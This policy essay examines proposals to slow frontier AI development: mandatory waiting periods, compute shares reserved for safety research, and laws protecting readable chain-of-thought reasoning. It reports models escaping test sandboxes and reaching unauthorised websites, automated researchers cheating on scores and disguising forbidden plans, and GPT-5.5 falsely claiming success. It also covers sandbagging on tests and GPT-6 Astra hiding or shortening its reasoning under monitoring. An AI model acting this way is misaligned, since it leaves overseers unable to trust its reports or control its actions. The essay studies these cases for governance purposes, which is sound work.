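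An early limit mostly lengthens the period before Automated Coder rather than the period after it, so whether it helps depends on which period is more dangerous. However, a government that plans to wait until Automated Coder before imposing a limit might change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after more dangerous ones have passed. All the members support trying a moderate limit immediately so that regulators and companies learn how to run a stricter one. Anthropic's 14-day wait might provide some of this practice even if it barely slows development.

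Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, also argues that developers should probably slow down now. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says they should do so until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

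Under Amodei's fifth principle, regulators would step in once a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that make a company stop only when it cannot show that a particular model is safe. Such plans may act too late if stopping takes longer than people expect. They also do not address other dangers, such as people stealing a company's algorithmic discoveries and using them to build something harmful. A waiting period avoids the timing problem because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has noticed anything wrong with it.

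### The delays that companies chose in 2026

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. He wants to use the time to protect the next model's weights (the numbers set during training) and improve its alignment, and he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January.

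Anthropic kept working during the delay, which was closer to a reallocation than a shutdown. The company moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now following, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily tell how much time Anthropic gave up, since it may have kept preparing its next model during the delay.

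In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company also slowed the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment.

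In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. By then, an agent on a training task had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. As of early December it was unclear whether the suspension had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

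A company that stops training can still earn money from its existing models. In early September OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Chips freed by a pause in training could have served some of those customers. Serving them would reduce the immediate loss of revenue, but not the loss of ground to competitors.

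In Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman say that the September suspension hurt OpenAI competitively, and that they decided on it without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Altman had already talked to staff that month about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Google showed no sign of joining one. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap to self-improvement.

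These episodes show that a leading company can stop part of its training for weeks and survive. But they are weak evidence that voluntary delay can slow the whole industry, because each company chose its own terms and could drop them at any time. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and he therefore wants a law.

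### Is Amodei's proposal too weak?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, calls the proposed waits "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, and says that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically. The bottom row of the table supports his view. With a 90-day wait, ability still grows elevenfold in nine months, though without the wait it would grow 512-fold. Amodei's outline already gives the agency the power to extend the wait, which would partly meet Yoon's objection if the agency used it soon enough.

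Zvi separately objects that much of the outline would do little to constrain companies. He supports independently audited risk reports, for example, but thinks that Meta, xAI or Anthropic itself could game them if they chose to. A fixed number of days is harder to game. A company could still dispute whether a given task counts as AI research, and auditors would need enough access to decide.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants its own proposal to become law. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, calls the essay very good but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, a draft it circulated in October, contained none of the essay's ideas. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the draft would have let a federal judge suspend a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death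 or severe injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws on AI. An Anthropic spokesperson called its policies "sensible".

Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and he promises to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests testing this prediction by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking the company to support it. Anthropic's past lobbying is a good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports, though it is little evidence of whether a 90-day wait would work.

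### Would incumbents be writing the rules?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to its own advantage. In August, three months before the waiting-period proposal, he attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, criticises the November essay on related grounds. He thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies keep out new competitors, and that Amodei does not consider who would control the regulator.

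These objections apply more to testing and approval than to a waiting period. A fixed wait involves no queue, and it would let a company sell a new model from the first day. A start-up that is not advancing the frontier would not have to wait. The leader would be unable to use its best model for research for up to three months, while followers could keep using the models they had. That seems unlikely to protect the leader, although a newcomer that caught up would then face the same rule with less money.

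Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to dismiss. AI Futures Project accepts a version of it, arguing that the more a rule relies on judgement, the easier it is for a government to punish a company it dislikes. The group argues that limits on compute shares would apply equally to every frontier company. A wait of a fixed number of days would also apply equally. But an agency that can lengthen the wait has some discretion again. A legislature that accepts Yoon's criticism and wants longer waits when danger grows therefore has to trust the agency more than Le Pogam would.

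In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to block legislation. President Trump, who has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress, could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, which Wiblin considers pretty hard to achieve at present levels of concern. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He expects narrower measures to have a better chance, such as requiring companies to prevent the theft of their models before training more powerful ones. This requirement would also slow any company with poor security.

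## How could a state direct computing power and staff toward safety research?

A state that limits the pace of AI development could also use an allocation rule to decide part of what companies do with the chips and researchers they can no longer use to go faster. AI Futures Project has the most detailed proposal, which would require companies to reserve at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety. A regulator would track how fast models were improving and adjust both percentages.

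### What the shares would do

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and must use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for published safety research. That leaves 5,000 for making its models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5,000 chips would, which is 5% of the company's compute and a fifth of the compute used for safety research. Capability research therefore has the equivalent of 10,000 chips, though a different assumption about spillover would change this figure a good deal.

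| Share of safety work that also advances capabilities | Chips' worth of capability research |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| 20% (the group's assumption) | 10,000 |
| 50% | 17,500 |
| All | 30,000 |

If the company used 50,000 chips for capability research before the rule, the group's assumption implies a cut of 80%. Even if all safety work advanced capabilities, the cut would be 40%, because the minimum for customers causes most of the slowing. Progress would probably slow by less than these percentages, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

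The shares don't limit how many chips a company owns. To gain one more chip for capability research, it has to buy twenty and use fourteen to serve customers and five for published safety research. That makes capability research expensive, but the fourteen chips serving customers earn money. A company that doubled its chips every year would again have the equivalent of 50,000 chips for capability research in a little over two years.

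This is one reason to adjust the shares according to results. AI Futures Project suggests using a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, and including some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. If the number rose too fast, the regulator would raise the minimum shares. But at 75% for customers and 25% for safety, no chips remain for capability research, and by the group's assumption spillover would still be worth 5,000. To get below that, the regulator would have to reduce safety research.

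Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research. Companies could also get around the rule by selling a partner access to a model, having the partner generate training data with it, and buying the data back, or by training on their records of customers' conversations. The group would have companies agree to do neither.

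### Why publish the research?

A regulator deciding what counts as safety research would know less about the work than the company did, and much of the work would mix safety and capability research. AI Futures Project tries to avoid this decision by requiring publication. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the code and results of whatever it ran on the chips reserved for safety research. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with every competitor. Publication would also make flagrant violations easy to notice.

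The incentive is probably weaker than this suggests. The company has to use the 25,000 chips for either published capability research or published safety research. A shared capability gain gives the company no lead over its rivals, but it may still make its products cheaper to run. Publication also removes the private advantage of good safety research, so the company might fill its quota with large, cheap experiments that teach people little. Donating the compute would partly solve this problem, because a nonprofit that asks for chips presumably wants the results.

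If companies had to publish every line of code, they might keep their best production code out of safety experiments, and researchers would then study systems less like the ones that matter. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, by prior agreement. Safety researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions case by case, but the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was published. Foreign competitors could also read the research. The group finds openness that leaks algorithmic secrets more attractive under an international agreement than in the United States alone, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

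Nobody knows yet which exceptions would work, so the group would begin with a safety minimum of about 5%. In the example that is 5,000 chips, few enough that the state could tolerate the company in effect using them all for capabilities. The regulator would revise the exceptions until the research advanced safety without advancing capabilities much, and then raise the minimum to about 25%. The group wants companies and the government to run a pilot with a minimum of roughly 5% to 20%, which it considers the most directly useful of the pilots it proposes.

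It also seriously considers an alternative that does not require publication. Auditors would verify that the company was using the reserved compute for safety and estimate how much it would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to allow for the spillover. This would protect trade secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication avoids.

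A compute share does not determine who does the work. A company could give its best researchers the 5,000 capability chips and leave the other 25,000 to newcomers. The state could also require a minimum share of staff to work on safety, but a company can change job titles more easily than it can disguise what its chips are doing. This problem may shrink as AI agents take over more of the research, because their number depends on compute rather than hiring.

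### Moving resources only after a threshold

Under IFP's definition of pacing, incentives to move compute and talent would apply only once a company's automated research crossed a risk threshold set by the government. IFP would not fix in advance what share of either should move. Fist and Khan, who explain the definition on the blog Noahpinion, give examples of where the resources could go. To spread the benefits of AI, companies could build applied tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. To make further automation safer, they could develop protocols for controlling AI systems or work on resilience, which reduces the harm that new capabilities can do, for example by using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software.

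The company in the example could use all 100,000 chips as it liked while it stayed below the threshold. If it crossed the threshold with 30,000 chips running automated research on its next model, the incentives would apply only to those 30,000.

A conditional rule costs companies little if the danger never appears. Fist and Khan hope that concrete thresholds will let people with very different expectations agree on a policy. IFP also wants near-term measures to have low costs or clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. A 70% and 25% rule imposed today would not meet that standard, but a 5% pilot might.

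But IFP does not say where the thresholds should be or how large the incentives would have to be, and a company that thought it was close to a decisive lead would not give that up for a small subsidy. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, to develop guidelines with input from industry. These would cover how companies should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and would include a plan for moving researchers and chips without making the companies commercially unviable. IFP does not think today's automation justifies carrying out such a plan, so for now it is asking for preparation.

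### Public money and prizes

A state can also pay for safety research instead of requiring it. IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and previously suggested a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommends $50 million to $100 million. CAISI could use some of this money for contracts with frontier companies, for example to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. IFP's proposals on resilience include another $80 million a year for a system that would detect new pathogens early.

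These sums would buy few chips. IFP says a rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million, and at that price CAISI's entire $84 million would buy fewer than 28. If each held 72 chips, as in a common Nvidia design, they would hold about 2,000 in total, compared with the 25,000 that the allocation rule would reserve at a single company in the example. Public money would probably achieve more if spent on independent tests and outside researchers, which an allocation rule does not guarantee.

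Prizes suit problems that have a clear goal but no obvious best team to fund. A 2010 law allows American agencies to offer them, and private donors can supply the money. IFP proposes prizes for verification technology, which would let outsiders check how a company or country uses its chips. The government could offer similar prizes for safety research wherever it had a reliable test of success, since a prize based on a poor test would reward people for exploiting the test's weaknesses.

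Any of these payments gives people a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe researchers who do this to win grants and companies that do it for good publicity. They also observe that people tend to count research as safety work simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A law that set a minimum level of spending on safety would face the same problem unless it also required publication or an independent audit.

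### Can anyone separate safety research from capability research?

Training from human feedback shows how closely safety research and work on capabilities can overlap. People compare a model's answers, and the training algorithm reinforces the kind they prefer. Developers use the method to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it could reasonably count as safety research. But people also prefer more competent answers. Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on two tests of human preference closely followed their general ability. If all training from human feedback counted toward a 25% minimum for safety research, a company could meet much of its obligation by improving its products.

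Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. It could improve safety by revealing that a model has a goal its developers did not intend. Ren and colleagues did not test whether it does improve safety, because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Researchers can also use their understanding of a model's internal workings to change it. Anthropic reports a 2026 experiment in which AI agents adjusted a model's internal representations while it was writing, to make it less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They then trained the model on the improved answers. Other researchers could try the same technique to improve a model's skills. A regulator who classified the project at the start would not know which uses would follow.

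Any policy that adjusts compute shares or sets thresholds needs capability tests, but these tests also give developers a target. Researchers created GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, hoping it would support experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores correlated with general ability about as closely as scores on ordinary capability tests did. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as one of its measures of knowledge. Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to aim at them, but it conflicts with a rule that companies must publish all their safety research.

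These examples support relying on publication rather than a fixed list of approved subjects, because a project's subject does not determine how people will use its results. A state might still exclude clear cases, such as training a chatbot on human feedback only to make it more popular.

### Do more capable models get better safety scores?

Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68. About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with the capability score.

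| What the safety test measures (higher scores are safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A company could improve its results in the first three rows just by training a larger model, so those results are a poor basis for crediting it with safety research. Results in the last three rows did not improve as models became more capable.

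The models in that study are now old, but newer work also finds mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for the main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with one another. In one test of bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text, but a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Results on this test correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

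Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A regulator that rewarded only refusals would encourage companies to make their models less useful without necessarily making them safer in other ways.

The choice of score can change the result even within a single test. Wang and colleagues examined a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. On the test's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models. Models with more general knowledge had higher main scores but were barely better at recognising harmless records. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models, but it disappeared when they compared 18.

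On tests that measure what models do rather than what they know, more capable models are often only slightly safer or no safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a widely used rating of general ability. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could resort to blackmail or leak information. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights test of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm.

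None of these studies measures spillover, the extent to which safety research makes models more capable. They test whether more capable finished models get better safety scores. A correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't show that safety research improves capability, and the lack of one doesn't rule it out. The 20% in AI Futures Project's example therefore remains an assumption. A pilot could measure it better if auditors recorded which published results companies later used in their frontier models.

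### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI agents running on reserved compute could do safety research without waiting for more people to train. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, examined whether models could speed up alignment research as they were speeding up AI development. In a larger study published in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

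For each problem, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on the small model and sharing the results. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H200 chip for about half an hour. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers or use the tests' own data for training, and another copy of Claude checked their code before it ran.

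The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raised a score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests so that a method received a total of zero if it failed to improve on any one of them, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

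The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke it.

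Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven problems that the people chose, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing fees, while the human researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. They suggest that people choose the tests and refine the promising methods that agents find.

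In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. This looks like a way for one generation of models to align the next with little time and data. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for results on Petri audits, which also produced the final score, so the 65% may overstate the improvement. The early version had also already had some training relevant to alignment.

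A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of a test in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from these attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so the true rate could be higher if it has trouble recognising its own cheating.

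### Would more chips buy more safety?

Chips do not seem to have been the main constraint for problems like these ten. At half an hour each, the 1,601 attempts would have used about 800 chip-hours of training, which the example's 25,000 reserved chips could in principle supply in two minutes. Running the agents and the tests would take additional compute, but the total would still be tiny compared with a quarter of a frontier company's compute. Larger sets of training examples did not improve results, and neither did starting from a human expert's idea.

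Access to others' results may have mattered more. In trials on sycophancy, the agents closed about six percentage points less of the gap when they could not read one another's findings, and nearly nine points less without the initial survey of existing research. One trial of each kind is weak evidence, but it supports the case for publication, since agents at one company could build on what agents at another had found.

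More compute would help with problems that take longer to appear. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to show up only when agents work for days, and observing them reliably may take many long runs. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. The AI Futures Project adds that safety work can need a lot of compute while a model is in use, for example to have other AI systems monitor it. Reserving 25,000 chips makes more sense for such work than for thousands of half-hour experiments.

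Extra compute cannot make up for the lack of a suitable test. The agents had well-defined problems and immediate scores, but no company can safely test whether a very capable model would betray it by giving the model the chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research therefore depends on judgements that people often get wrong. They think automated work could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. They point out that current models already misreport difficult work, citing GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed success in 29% of cases when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

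More research can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten relied on the same method, and that method had a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were wrong would be at least 5%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would not bring it below that. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in automated research than in human research, because AI agents share the same training and often the same underlying model.

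AI Futures Project's plan to raise the minimum for safety research once the research is producing enough progress requires a way to measure that progress. A regulator could follow capabilities on an index, but it has no comparable index for safety. If it counted published papers or improvements on existing tests, automated researchers could produce huge numbers of both without necessarily reducing the risk. Outside experts would have to judge whether the work had reduced the risk, and some of the reserved compute might do more good if they used it to check results than if it were used to produce more.

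## Can a law require particular safety methods?

Unlike an allocation rule, which can fund safety research, a method mandate obliges a company to use the findings. A legislature can write a mandate in four forms: it can prescribe a technique, set a required test result, require a process such as testing before release, or require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe).

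The form of a rule matters a good deal even for a single technique. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Other AI systems can read those steps and alert people if a model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. A legislature that wanted to keep the steps useful for monitoring could choose any of the rules in the table.

| Form | Example | Does the developer know what to do? | How fast does the rule age? | Can a developer obey it in letter only? |
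|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Automated graders may not see a model's reasoning during training | Yes, exactly | Fast, if the technique stops working | Yes, if something else makes the reasoning less informative |
| Measured result | A model may alter its reasoning on request in at most 10% of tests | It knows the target but must find the means | As fast as the test does | Yes, by training for the test |
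| Process | The developer must test how readable the reasoning is and publish the result before release | It knows the steps but not how good the result must be | Slowly | Very easily, since a bad result has no consequences |
| Safety case | The developer must show that it would notice dangerous behaviour in time | Not until reviewers have decided some cases | Most slowly | Yes, if the reviewer is weak or too trusting |

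A precise rule has some value even when it is crude. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. For the same reason, a rule that prescribes a technique suits a regulator with few experts. An inspector can check whether a grading program received a model's reasoning, but may be unable to judge whether a 300-page safety case is sound.

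### Why protect a model's written reasoning?

A model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out and help investigators afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, led an inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). Safety research also relies on this evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method that cut one model's covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of tests. The company says these results depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning.

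Training can make this evidence unreliable. If a grader lowers a model's score whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. One remedy is to hide the reasoning from the grader, which OpenAI recommended in September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. AI Futures Project considers it safer but more expensive to build a model without training against its reasoning. The added expense is an argument for a law, because a company that accepts it alone may fall behind its competitors.

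In March 2026 there was also good evidence that models could not easily disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities. They gave more than 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time, although the same models could control their final answers in 38% to 69% of cases. One model flagged its use of a forbidden word and then used the word four more times. OpenAI found the results encouraging, and the leading researchers would have supported a legislator who wanted to protect readable reasoning that spring.

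### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing, and reports that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in one set of tests, when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter it in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra sometimes wrote much less once researchers told it that somebody was monitoring its reasoning, and in some simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning.

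This does not show that Astra behaves worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it produced roughly half as many serious warning flags as Sol. But monitors can only flag bad behaviour they can detect, so the result is a little less reassuring than it would have been for an older model.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) then looked for causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and data generated by other models could increase a model's control over its writing. Both measures are imperfect proxies for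 monitorability, but the researchers expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

The March study had found almost the opposite about one common kind of reinforcement learning, which cut models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold. A legislature that relied on that finding might have favoured a training method that can do harm in other conditions. The decline has also continued since September. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that in some tests the model is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring.

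### How would each rule have fared?

If a law passed in the spring had forbidden companies to show a model's reasoning to automated graders, a company could have obeyed it and still built a model like Astra. Better text prediction, a new architecture and model-generated data can all weaken monitoring even if no grader sees the model's reasoning. OpenAI published its own recommendation after Astra's release, so the recommendation does not show how the company trained that model. The law would have removed one cause of weaker monitoring, but it might also have persuaded people that the problem was solved.

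A limit on the measured result would have had more force. With a ceiling of 10%, GPT-5.5 Thinking would have passed and both Sol and Astra would have failed. If Pachocki and colleagues are right about the trend, such a ceiling would in effect halt frontier development until somebody found a way to make capable models readable again. Companies would have strong reasons to dispute the test. Models control their reasoning less well when it is longer, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time at 10,000 characters, so a company that could choose the length could lower its model's score by choosing a longer one. The test also has a more basic weakness, because it measures whether a model can alter its reasoning when asked, which is only loosely related to whether it would hide something unasked.

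A duty to test and publish would have made no difference to Astra, since OpenAI did both voluntarily. It would matter more for a competitor that would otherwise choose not to test.

Under a safety-case rule, OpenAI would have had to argue that something else made up for the less informative reasoning, and its monitoring system is a candidate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, with an alert to follow within 30 minutes. The whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers. A reviewer would have to decide whether it is an adequate substitute, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the reviewer's judgment.

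OpenAI has since proposed a combination of these forms. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed capability thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The thresholds would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards, and the criteria for passing the first one would focus on monitorability, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A week earlier, Pachocki had asked developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, but its researchers found that better prediction helps models reason without writing anything down. Progress towards a threshold therefore makes the condition for passing it harder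 to meet, which may be desirable in a safety rule. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### Rules that depend on a proxy

Legislators who protected readable reasoning would be using it as a proxy for their real goal, which is for people to notice dangerous behaviour in time. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule's proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, and finds such rules especially common in the regulation of new technologies.

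Some laws written for a specific technology cover too little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a system that sent missiles along an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a circuit, so they were never legally in orbit. The Soviet Union did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979. In 1992 the US Congress wrote a law on home copying of digital music because it expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. The law's definition of a recording left out those stored on computer hard drives, and a court later held that an early MP3 player fell outside the law. A ban on showing a model's reasoning to graders could fail in the same way if models came to do their most important reasoning without writing it down.

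A rule can also cover too much. Congress aimed a 1998 copyright provision at physical "black boxes" for decoding films and music, but those boxes never became common, and courts applied the provision to software and even to web links. In AI, a ban on all training that shapes a model's reasoning would be simpler to enforce than a ban on harmful training alone. But it would have outlawed the training OpenAI used in 2025 to reduce covert actions by its models, which taught them to reason about a written set of rules before acting.

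One answer is goal-based wording, which states the purpose and leaves the method open. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model it classes as High capability. That wording applies to Astra as well as it did to its predecessors. But it gives engineers little help in deciding what to build, and OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. The Institute suggests the less ambitious step of adding a clear statement of purpose to the specific rules, which would help courts decide cases the drafters did not foresee.

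The Institute also recommends frequent review. An expiry date would force a review, because the requirement would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. But confidence in readable reasoning fell within six months, and few legislatures renew a law every six months. A company that dislikes a rule would also only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than getting a law repealed.

Delegation is faster because the legislature sets the goal and an agency keeps a list of accepted techniques, which it can revise at any time. The list could be a default, with developers free to use another method if they show that it works at least as well. A small company would then know what to do, and nobody would have to rely on a technique that had stopped working. This seems the best of the three answers for AI, though it gives the agency the kind of discretion that worries critics of Amodei's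 plan. The agency would also need to learn quickly when a technique was failing, but much of the evidence about Astra came from the company that built it.

### Safety cases as a condition for going on

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to training as well as release, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough.

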